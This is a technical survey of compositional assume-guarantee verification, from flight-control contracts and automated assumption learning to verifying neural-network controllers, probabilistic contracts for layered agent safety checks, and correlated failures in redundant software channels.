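Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that no circular rule in the class he studies can be both sound (it never proves anything false) and complete (it can prove everything true). Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that several existing rules are incomplete. They also give a circular rule that is sound and complete, but it requires the verifier to find auxiliary assertions, which are statements beyond the property itself. Incompleteness is much less dangerous than unsoundness, since at worst engineers fail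 to prove a correct design.

### Contracts in an aircraft design

In an early study, *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2012) took the method from an architecture diagram to an automated proof, using a model of an aircraft's flight control system. One requirement was that the automatic controls must never command a sharp change in pitch, even if a component fails. The researchers expressed this as limits on the size of the pitch command and on how much it could change from one step to the next.

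To tolerate failures, the design needs two copies of the flight guidance system. The researchers added them using *design patterns*, ready-made changes to an architecture that have contracts of their own. They wanted each pattern to need verification only once, so that later projects could reuse the result with different parameters. They implemented four:

- Replication makes copies of a component and requires them to run on separate hardware.
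- Leader Selection makes the copies agree on which of them is in charge. It assumes that at least one copy works and that the copies communicate in step.
- PALS ("physically asynchronous, logically synchronous") makes computers with slightly different clocks behave as though they ran in step. It assumes that the hardware and operating system meet certain time limits.
- Fusion combines several outputs into one, for instance by voting or averaging.

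The contracts of some patterns guarantee what others assume. Leader Selection needs a working copy, which Replication provides, and synchronous communication, which PALS provides. The remaining assumptions are about the platform, such as its timing and probability of failure, and other tools have to check them.

For a system with n components, the method requires n + 1 checks. One check per component shows that its assumptions follow from the system's assumptions and the contracts of neighbouring components. The last shows that the system's guarantee follows from all the contracts together. In the flight control example, the two guidance systems exchange data and so depend on each other. The researchers handled this circular dependence by induction over time. Neither guidance system needed the other's guarantee at the same time step, so the tool could break the cycle automatically. Each component's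 assumptions and guarantees filled between half a page and a page, and a model checker proved this level of the design in about five seconds.

Those five seconds cover only the reasoning about contracts. Engineers verify the components separately, and if they use conventional means such as testing, which the method allows, the result for the aircraft is no stronger than the tests. The proof also assumes that at least one guidance system is active at all times. The tool treated all components as running in step, with a delay of one step between them. If a system runs differently, its design may still be wrong even when the tool finds no error. Cofer and colleagues completed the project in 12 months and call it just a start. They do not report how long it takes to check the whole system at once, so the study shows that the workflow is practical but not how much effort it saves.

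### Finding the right contracts

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the contracts. The assumption between two components must be strong enough to prove the goal for one of them and weak enough for the other to satisfy. A planner could easily avoid obstacles given a perfect position estimate, but no localiser can provide one, and an error bound of 5 m, which any localiser could meet, would be too loose for any planner to use. A limit such as "at most 0.3 m" is easy to find because it is a single number, whereas an assumption about a communication protocol may have to describe every permitted order of messages. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the approach on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstraction modules, simplified models that stand in for parts of the system.

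Algorithms can find some assumptions automatically. For a component M1 and a safety property P, the *weakest assumption* is the one satisfied by exactly those neighbours with which M1 ensures P. Păsăreanu and colleagues search for it with L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown finite-state machine by asking questions. The search has four steps:

1. L* proposes short sequences of events at the interface. For each one, a model checker determines whether M1 would still satisfy P if its neighbour behaved that way.
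2. From the answers, L* builds a small state machine as a candidate assumption.
3. The model checker tests whether M1 ensures P under the candidate. If it does not, the candidate is too weak, and L* uses the counterexample to improve it.
4. The model checker tests whether M2 satisfies the candidate. If it does, the proof is complete. If it does not, the model checker replays the counterexample on M1. Either this reveals a real violation of P, or the candidate was too strong and L* revises it.

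In one example, an input process passes data to an output process and waits for an acknowledgement. Inputs and outputs must alternate. The first candidate assumption allowed the output process to acknowledge data without producing output, so the input process could accept two inputs in a row. The second candidate ruled this out and passed both tests. The algorithm can stop there even if a weaker assumption exists, because it needs only a sufficient one. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, so the search always ends. However, the method needs finite-state models of both components and can't be applied directly to a large neural network.

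The measured savings are smaller than the arithmetic of state explosion suggests. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested their method on a model of flight software for NASA's Mars rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources. With five users, checking the whole system took 28 seconds and learning assumptions took 35. With six, learning took 92 seconds, while the whole-system check exceeded the limits of the experiment. For a model of a petrol station with five customers, the whole-system check took less than a second and learning took 47 seconds, although the researchers had chosen a property that was hard for their method.

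*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tried every way of splitting each system in a set into two parts. Checking the parts separately could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only slightly larger ones. Splitting a system saves work only if the assumption is much simpler than the component it stands for, and many splits have no such assumption.

Contracts written by experts have given better results on a harder problem. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) studies a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of data consistent. Proving the protocol safe for any number of servers requires an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step and implies the safety property. The proof about the invariant for the whole protocol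 took 1,686 steps. When Dardik and Kang divided the protocol into three components with contracts, the proofs took 61, 123 and 188 steps, 372 in total. An automated tool failed to find an invariant for the whole protocol but found one for the smallest component. The researchers had to write the other two components' invariants by hand.

The gain in computing time was less impressive. On a simpler protocol for database transactions, the tool took 35 seconds to process the whole system and 30 to process the slowest of its three components. Dividing the system saved time only when the tool processed the components in parallel, because processing them one after another would have taken longer than processing the whole system.

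The contracts also made the MongoDB protocol easier to change. One contract is that the servers never elect two leaders for the same term. The election component guarantees this and the component that stores the request log relies on it, so engineers could introduce a different election method without proving the log component correct again. But Dardik and Kang chose the components and wrote all the contracts themselves, and they describe automating the contract writing as a significant research problem in its own right.

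## Verifying systems that contain neural networks

The automated search for contracts cannot handle a large neural network, but researchers have found several ways to account for one in a compositional argument. They can leave it out of the analysis and calculate what the other components need from it, or replace it with measurements of how often it errs. They can divide it, or train separate controllers for separate jobs, so that each piece is small enough to check. They can also prove what they can about the rest of the system and rely on tests for the network.

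### What tools can prove about a network directly

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so proofs about it are possible. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and outputs the result or zero, whichever is larger. A verifier takes a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and checks whether any input in the region breaks the condition. For an exact answer, it may have to consider separately the cases where a neuron outputs zero and where it doesn't, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. Current tools therefore calculate, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If the condition holds throughout the output range, it holds for every input in the region. If not, the range may be too wide, and the tool has to tighten it.

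*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that tests such tools on networks in isolation. When a network controls a machine, a proof must also cover the effects of its repeated actions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. The tools begin with a set of possible starting states. They calculate a set containing every command the network could give, then a set containing every state the machine could reach by the next control step, and repeat. If none of these sets includes a forbidden state, the tool has proved that the machine can't reach one from those starting states during the period covered.

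In one problem, a car ahead brakes suddenly and a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. Verifying that a small drone climbs to a set height within five seconds was much harder. One tool needed 33 seconds and another 58 minutes. A third succeeded only after its developers cut the range of each starting position and speed to a hundredth of its original size. No tool could verify that a spacecraft obeys a speed limit as it approaches another craft, even though its simulated flights looked stable. The sets that the tools calculate are always slightly too large, and the excess can grow at every step.

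None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, and the tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025. The training method greatly affected verification time. One tool took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The results also depend on how the model connects the network to the machine. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth found a violation because it modelled the network as reacting continuously rather than once every 0.05 seconds.

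The controllers in the competition take at most 12 numbers as input. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers. A proof about a controller that takes such images as input would also need a description of every image the camera might produce at a given place, in any weather.

### Leaving the network out

TaxiNet takes an image of that size as input. It is a 24-layer network for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

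*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed applying assume-guarantee reasoning to such systems. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate the assumption from the other components. They put the controller and a model of the plane's motion on one side of the boundary, and the camera and network on the other. To find mistakes in the controller, they first check their side with perfect estimates. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and proceed as follows:

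1. They add an error state, which the model enters when the plane breaks the safety property.
2. They also mark as an error every state from which the plane can reach the error state before the network gives another estimate. No estimate could save the plane at that point.
3. They combine states that are indistinguishable at the interface. If one member of a group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
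4. They delete the errors. The remaining state machine accepts exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the plane safe.

The result is the weakest assumption, which the L* algorithm would otherwise have to approach by trial and error. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy this assumption. The calculation does not use the network's internals, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of parameters. It does depend on the number of possible outputs, which the researchers limit by dividing distances and angles into a few intervals. Păsăreanu reports in a talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, that the method can handle networks with hundreds of outputs.

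The assumption allows harmless errors. In the talk's worked example, the network reports one of three intervals for distance and one of three for angle, so it has nine possible answers. When the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side of the centre line and has turned by more than 11.66 degrees, three of these answers are acceptable: the correct distance and angle, a position near the centre line with the correct angle, or the correct distance with a nearly straight heading. The other six can lead to a violation. Developers can test the network against this assumption and train it to avoid only the dangerous errors, which is easier than training it to be right every time.

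Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption is infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose monitoring the assumption while the plane is moving and putting the plane into a safe state if the network violates it. But the assumption refers to the plane's true position, which the plane may have no way to measure except through the network. The researchers therefore also calculate a second assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, which they can do because the estimates determine the steering commands and the model gives the plane's response to each command.

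An assumption that uses less information has to be at least as strict, so the monitor may stop a plane that is in no danger. The researchers used a probabilistic model checker to estimate how often this would happen with a more accurate and a less accurate network. The safety proof covers every possible network and all weather, as long as the plane moves as the model predicts and has a safe state to go to. A gust of wind missing from the model could still push the plane off the taxiway while every estimate looked acceptable.

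### Measuring perception in each scenario

The weakest assumption gives no indication of how safe the plane is if the network sometimes violates it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate the probability of an error instead. They replace the camera and network with a table that gives, for each true position, the probability of each answer. To fill in the table, they run the network on images taken at known positions and count the answers. If N(s, y) is the number of images from position s for which the network answered y, the estimated probability of that answer is

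α(y | s) = N(s, y) / Σ N(s, y′),

where the sum covers all possible answers y′.

Watson and colleagues make a separate table for each condition, because one table for all conditions would be misleading. TaxiNet classified the plane's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. When the plane was near the centre line and pointing roughly straight, the network classified its heading correctly in 499 dark images but as turned to one side in 621. A *scenario* is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark.

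Each answer leads to a steering command, and each command leads to a new position, so the table also gives the probability of moving from any position to any other in one step. Repeating this for all the steps in a scenario produces a summary with two parts. The matrix A contains the probability of starting at one position and finishing at another without an error. The list b contains the probability, for each starting position, that the plane leaves the permitted range at some point. The summary of two scenarios in a row is

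(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the probability of an error in the first scenario to the probability of completing the first without an error and then having one in the second. In an example from the paper, a system in state 1 has a 20 per cent chance of an error, a 60 per cent chance of staying in state 1 and a 20 per cent chance of moving to state 2, where the chance of an error is 10 per cent. If the same scenario occurs twice, the total probability of an error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

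For TaxiNet, the researchers assumed at least a 90 per cent probability that the plane starts centred and straight, and calculated the worst case under that assumption.

| Lighting, 20 steps each | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

With a single table, engineers would overestimate the danger of a bright taxiway tenfold and greatly underestimate that of a dark one.

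Calculating all the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop, and combining them took almost no time. The model checker PRISM took 7 seconds to analyse two bright scenarios as a single system and 482 seconds to analyse 64. Dividing the problem therefore saves time only for long sequences, or when engineers want to compare many sequences.

A designer may not know in advance which scenarios will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the starting position that holds again at the end of every scenario, so that the same error bound applies to each one. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, that bound is 30.6 per cent per scenario. They also analysed a simulated model race car whose perception network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The bound was zero if the track had only straight segments, 13 per cent per segment if it could also include right turns,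 and 74 per cent if it could include left turns too. These results could help a team decide which part of the car to improve, but would hardly justify approving the car.

The calculation is exact, but Watson and colleagues treat the measured frequencies as the true probabilities. An earlier analysis of TaxiNet, which Păsăreanu describes in the talk, added confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images. Both analyses also treat every image as an independent draw from the table. But a skid mark that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next, and several similar errors in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread out. Watson and colleagues advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models of the vehicles are so simplified.

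### Splitting the network itself

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) present CoVeNN, a program that divides a neural network into consecutive parts, with a contract at each cut. The contract is a list of ranges, one for each number that passes from the earlier part to the later one. The earlier part must keep its outputs within these ranges, and the later part must produce an acceptable result for all inputs within them. Nobody could write these contracts by hand, but a verifier can calculate them without anyone needing to know what the numbers mean.

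The aim is to save memory. Leading verifiers store information about the whole network on a graphics processor, and Duong and colleagues found that two of the best ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte processor once an image classifier had more than nine blocks of layers. The largest networks in the annual competition had grown only from 6 layers to 21.

Finding suitable ranges takes some trial and error. In the CoVeNN example, the input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the first output must always exceed the second. Two numbers cross the cut. The verifier first calculates that they lie within ±5 and ±10, which is correct but too wide to prove the property. CoVeNN then searches and finds values within ±2 and ±4, but other inputs might produce larger ones. It next tries ±3 and ±5, which lie in between. The verifier cannot prove these ranges, but its attempt shows that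 ±4 and ±7 are correct, and those are narrow enough to prove the property of the second part.

The researchers tested seven networks with 20 properties each and allowed an hour per property. The ResNets classify images, and the VAEs compress and reconstruct them. NeuralSAT is one of the two verifiers that CoVeNN can use for the individual parts.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Proved by NeuralSAT alone | Proved by CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
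|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6 | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 |
| VAE base | 20 | 10,000 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 5 |

Using NeuralSAT as its verifier, CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT alone. Without the step that adjusts the ranges, it proved 45. Using αβ-CROWN instead, it proved 59, compared with 11 for αβ-CROWN alone. It achieved these results without dividing any network into more than three parts.

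These results are mathematical proofs, but each covers very little. For the classifiers, each proof shows that small changes to the pixels of one picture do not change the answer. The thirteen proofs about ResNet36 therefore cover only small changes to 13 pictures, and they do not show that the answers are correct. The contracts are also less reusable than the warehouse robot's, because their ranges are valid only for one property and one set of trained weights.

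### Training components to meet contracts

Developers can also divide the control task before training. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each kind of track segment that a simulated race car might meet. They proved that each controller drives the car safely through its segment and leaves it in a state from which the next controller can take over. Their proof therefore covers tracks of any length made from these segments. The car senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, and Păsăreanu describes this kind of proof as intractable for systems that use camera images instead.

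*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the idea to teams whose members have different abilities. In one of its test environments, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze with locked gates. Each gate opens when the pieces stand on the right pressure plates, and the king must reach a throne. An algorithm divides the task into single events, such as "press the blue plate for the second time". The contract for each event specifies a time limit, a required probability of success and what should happen next, but not which piece does the job.

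The program repeatedly assigns events to pieces, trains each piece for its own events, measures how often it succeeds, and then changes the assignments or the required probabilities. After 0.94 million training steps, the king pressed the first yellow plate only 1 per cent of the time and reached the throne 55 per cent of the time, so the program switched to another route. By 2.75 million steps, every piece succeeded at its remaining events at least 98 per cent of the time. In three other environments, the trained teams completed every final evaluation run in all five repetitions. Competing methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train.

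Klukas and Neary prove that components that satisfy their contracts still do so when combined. A trained component's contract requires the stated probability of success from the worst possible starting position, but the program only estimates this from sample runs, and Klukas and Neary note that the estimates are not certified lower bounds. The proof also assumes that only one event is in progress at a time and that waiting pieces never get in the way. The experiments store learned behaviour in tables rather than neural networks, so they show that contracts can organise training but not that the method works for large networks.

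### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Most real systems contain parts that engineers can prove correct, parts they can only test, and bought-in parts for which they rely on the manufacturer. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines all three kinds of evidence in one argument. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds, and a level of confidence in that bound. A computer-checked proof gives a probability of 1. Tests in a simulator give a bound that depends on the number of runs and failures. For an assumption, such as reliance on a manufacturer, the engineer enters both figures by hand. The program then works out what the contracts guarantee together and prints a tree showing which proofs, tests and assumptions support each conclusion.

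Their main example is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car ahead. It measures that distance by taking the median of readings from three sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera that uses machine learning, has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within a metre, for example, then the median is too, whatever the camera's reading, because two of the three readings are within that range. Vin and colleagues prove this in Lean and also prove that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short.

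The proof about the sensors covers the 35 per cent of simulated situations in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply, so the program can run all its tests on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours of simulation, it established with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of situations. The same amount of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55 per cent, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes. More testing could not raise the result above 99 per cent, because the brakes are only assumed to perform as required at least 99 per cent of the time.

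In the second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Proofs and assumptions about its sensors and motors cover 53 per cent of situations. After eight hours, the combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81 per cent on the success rate, and testing alone gave 99.61 per cent, both at 99.9 per cent confidence. The combined method thus cut the upper bound on the failure rate by about half, as one would expect if about half the situations no longer need a test.

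The overall result is statistical, although many of the steps are proofs. It holds for the simulator and the mixture of situations the engineers chose, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Their rules also require all the evidence to be independent. The figures are little evidence of how neural networks would perform, because neither example tests a real one. In the car example, the "camera" reading is the true distance plus a small random error. A real network might make the same large mistake every time it meets an unusual vehicle, and the tests would detect this only if the simulator produced such vehicles.

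### The distance to language models

ResNet36, the largest network in the CoVeNN experiments, has 706,000 parameters. The small language model that Albinhassan and colleagues used to plan household tasks has 4 billion, more than 5,000 times as many, and leading models are larger. Text input is another obstacle. A picture remains recognisably the same if every pixel changes slightly, so a proof about all such changes has a clear meaning. Text has no comparable set of changes, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a customer's letter and a complete rewording can preserve it.

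Assumption generation avoids the problem of size because it needs only a model of the components around the network. Păsăreanu's talk lists "Assumptions for LLMs?" as future work. The method should suit the refund agent if its language model can issue only a few kinds of command and the requirement concerns those commands, as the rule about staff approval does. It would not help with a requirement to refund only justified claims, because no model of the shop can predict which claims are justified in the way that a model of the taxiing plane can predict its position from its steering commands. A monitor would therefore have nothing to compare the language model's answers with.

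The shop could measure the language model's error rate by collecting letters, having staff decide which claims are justified, and counting the model's mistakes, much as Watson and colleagues did with images. The measured rate would apply only while conditions stayed the same, as with the self-driving car's test miles, but customers who discover a wording that reliably wins refunds will use it more often.

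## Combining probabilistic guarantees

The error rate of the shop's language model is a measurement rather than a proof, but engineers can still use it in a compositional argument. A *probabilistic contract* adds a probability p to the assumption A and the guarantee G of an ordinary contract. As Vin and colleagues define it, a trace satisfies the contract if it meets the guarantee or violates the assumption. The component must then achieve

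P(A ⇒ G) ≥ p,

where the probability covers all the traces the system could produce under stated conditions. With p = 0.99, one trace in a hundred may break the contract, and the contract sets no limit on how badly.

A component can score well by this definition simply because its assumption rarely holds. Suppose the warehouse robot's localiser has a contract that guarantees accuracy only when the lights are on. The lights are on in a tenth of runs, and the localiser is inaccurate in half of those. It breaks its contract in only 5 per cent of runs, so the contract holds with probability 0.95. A buyer should therefore also ask for P(G | A), the probability that the guarantee holds in runs that meet the assumption, which here is 0.5.

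Probabilistic guarantees are often the strongest that learned components allow. Nobody can list in advance the images that TaxiNet will misread. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to a safe plan in one run and an unsafe plan in the next. But engineers don't have to put a probability on everything. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) presents an early version of the theory in which some inputs vary at random and others are unrestricted, and shows that such contracts still compose. For example, a robot's contract could assume a known distribution for sensor noise and still have to hold wherever people stand.

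### Three layers for an agent

A position paper from May 2026 proposes an architecture of this kind for agents built on language models. Each of its three layers checks something that depends on information the previous layer does not yet have. In the paper's main example, a caregiver tells a robot in a care home to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check whether the residents have drunk enough, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

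| Layer | What it checks | Information it needs | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan fits the request, the rules and the user's permissions | The plan, before the robot moves | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Whether the robot may act under present conditions | Sensor readings and current restrictions | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
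| Functional | Whether the robot's motion stays within physical limits | The motion itself | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The layers can also adjust the robot's freedom by capping quantities such as speed and force and by declaring zones off limits. The software applies the lowest cap on each quantity and excludes every zone that any layer has excluded, so no layer can relax another's limits. For instance, because the corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit, the operational layer lets the robot through only at reduced speed. If conditions get worse, it can scale back the plan, stop the robot safely or ask a person to take over. Layers also send reports upwards. When the functional layer finds furniture blocking the way in Room 18, it sends the operational layer a new obstacle map.

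The researchers argue that an agent needs at least three separately certified stages. Two runs can have the same plan but take place in different conditions, only one of which permits the plan, and checking the plan alone can't distinguish them. Even when the plan and conditions are the same, the robot may bump into someone in one run and not in the other. Postponing every check until all the information is in does not help, because by then the robot may have acted on an unauthorised plan, and physical actions often can't be undone.

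This shows that some checks must happen at different times, but not that different components must carry them out, because a single program could run throughout and check each condition when the information arrives. The researchers answer that such a program is a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, but that definition makes any counterexample impossible. There is still a reasonable case for visible boundaries, because they let an auditor measure each check separately.

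The number three also depends on the task. For the refund agent's approval rule, one check just before the payment leaves is enough, because nothing irreversible has happened by then. A verifier can also sometimes do its work before motion begins. The tools described earlier proved in advance that a car with a neural controller keeps its distance from a braking car, whatever movements the model allows. The researchers object that advance proofs inherit the errors of the world model or are too cautious to be practical. These objections are often correct, but engineers have to establish that case by case.

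### What the layer probabilities guarantee

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees. A run is safe if all three do. In the worst case the layers fail in different runs, so their failure probabilities add up:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

With probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the layers fail in 2, 3 and 1 per cent of runs, so the system is safe in at least 94 per cent. This holds even if the failures are not independent. It is a Boole–Fréchet bound, and Salako (2025) points out in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* that such bounds are the best possible when only the individual probabilities are known. The system can't be safer than its weakest layer, so the true figure lies between 94 and 97 per cent.

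Engineers who know more can calculate the exact value from the chain rule of probability:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU.

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer meets its guarantee when the user layer has met its own, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer meets its guarantee when both earlier layers have met theirs. If the three factors are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.995, the system is safe with probability 0.956. The operational layer's 0.98 is higher than its overall 0.97 because the user layer has removed some plans that would have caused problems later. This effect would have to be measured for a real user layer, since one that mostly rejected easy plans would lower the later probabilities.

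The simple bound weakens as layers are added. If each layer succeeds with probability 0.99, the bound for twenty layers is only 0.80, and for a hundred it is zero. Assuming that the layers fail independently raises the twenty-layer figure only slightly, to about 0.82 (0.99^20). To guarantee 0.99 for the whole system, each of the twenty layers could fail in at most one run in 2,000.

### A mistake in the pairwise bound

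The simple bound counts a run twice if two layers fail in it. The three-layer proposal tries to correct for this by adding the probability of joint failure for every pair of layers:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(F_U ∩ F_O) + P(F_U ∩ F_F) + P(F_O ∩ F_F),

where F_U, F_O and F_F are the events in which each layer fails. The inequality points the wrong way. If all three layers fail in the same run, the simple bound counts that run three times and the correction removes it three times, so the formula treats it as safe. Suppose the layers always fail together, with probability q. The right-hand side is then 3(1 − q) − 2 + 3q = 1, although the system is safe only with probability 1 − q.

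The formula is an upper bound on safety. It follows from the second Bonferroni inequality, which gives a *lower* bound on the probability that at least one of several events occurs. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) states the inequality in this form.

The proposal's appendix contains a counterexample to its supposed lower bound. It assumes layer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, a joint failure rate of 2 per cent for each pair and 0.4 per cent for all three. The formula gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826. The appendix also calculates 0.857 from the chain rule, which is exact too and should therefore give 0.826. The results differ because the appendix sets p_O|U at 0.94, whereas a joint failure rate of 2 per cent for the first two layers implies 0.87/0.95, or about 0.916.

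A valid version adds only two of the three pairs:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(F_U ∩ F_O) + P(F_O ∩ F_F).

A run in which everything fails now counts three times and is subtracted twice, so it is correctly counted once. The bound holds for any two pairs, and the two with the highest joint failure rates give the strongest bound. It is 0.81 for the appendix's figures and exactly 1 − q for layers that always fail together.

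This is a special case of Hunter's bound, which *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) gives for any number of events. The pairs must form a tree, linking all the events without a loop. In a long sequence, the natural choice is to link each event to the next, as *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) does for successive moments on a robot's path. If each of the 19 adjacent pairs among the twenty layers fails together in 0.5 per cent of runs, the guarantee rises from 0.80 to 0.895.

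### Chains and redundant channels

The three layers form a chain, because each protects against different dangers and all of them must work. Redundant channels protect against the same danger, so the system fails only if every channel fails. Correlation between failures has opposite effects in the two cases, as the table shows for two components that each fail in 1 per cent of runs.

| How the failures coincide | Chain fails | Redundant pair fails |
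|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 2% | 0% |
| Independently | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Always in the same run | 1% | 1% |

For fixed individual failure rates, positive correlation between layers makes a chain safer because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. The proposal's appendix warns that the true risk rises with the rate of joint failure, but this is wrong unless the layers also fail more often individually. For n equally reliable layers, correlation can change the chain's failure probability by at most a factor of n.

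Independence matters far more when channels are redundant. Two channels that each fail on one demand in 10,000 (10^-4) fail together on one in 100 million (10^-8) only if their failures are independent. The individual probabilities alone guarantee only that the probability of both failing is at most 10^-4, the same bound as for a single channel.

Independence is hard to achieve because some demands are harder than others, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain. If θ_A and θ_B are the channels' failure probabilities on a particular demand, and p_A and p_B are their averages over all demands, then

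P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both channels. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 1 per cent of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each channel's overall failure rate is then 10^-4. Even if the channels fail independently on any given hard demand, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-6, a hundred times the 10^-8 expected under full independence.

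Testing cannot establish whether failures are independent at such low rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that joint failures occur less than once in 100 million demands, testers would need to run about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

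Littlewood and Rushby found one arrangement in which multiplying the probabilities is valid. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either a main system with about 100,000 lines of code or a much simpler hard-wired backup can shut down the reactor. The complex channel A fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, and p_B is now the probability that it has one. They assume pessimistically that a faulty B fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault does not depend on the current demand, so the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

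Assessors must still allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They do this by adding a term C, which makes the bound C + p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value for C. If A fails once in 1,000 demands (p_A = 10^-3) and assessors put the chance of a fault in B at 1 per cent (p_B = 10^-2), the bound is 2 × 10^-5. An AI system paired with a small verified monitor has the same structure. A proof about the monitor lowers p_B but does not make it zero, because the specification may be wrong.

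The same layers can form a chain for one danger and a redundant pair for another. If the user layer and the operational layer are both meant to keep the robot out of a forbidden room, one can make up for the other's mistake, but perhaps not if both rely on the same language model. Stacking several safeguards, known as *defence in depth*, adds no protection if their failures are perfectly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often prioritize safety techniques with unusual failure modes, even over techniques that fail less often but in the same cases as the rest.

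### How often programs and models fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program ran on a million test cases. More than one program failed in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students made the same geometry mistakes, and the programs that shared faults came from both universities.

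AI coding agents have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents that used different models and three programming languages. It found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

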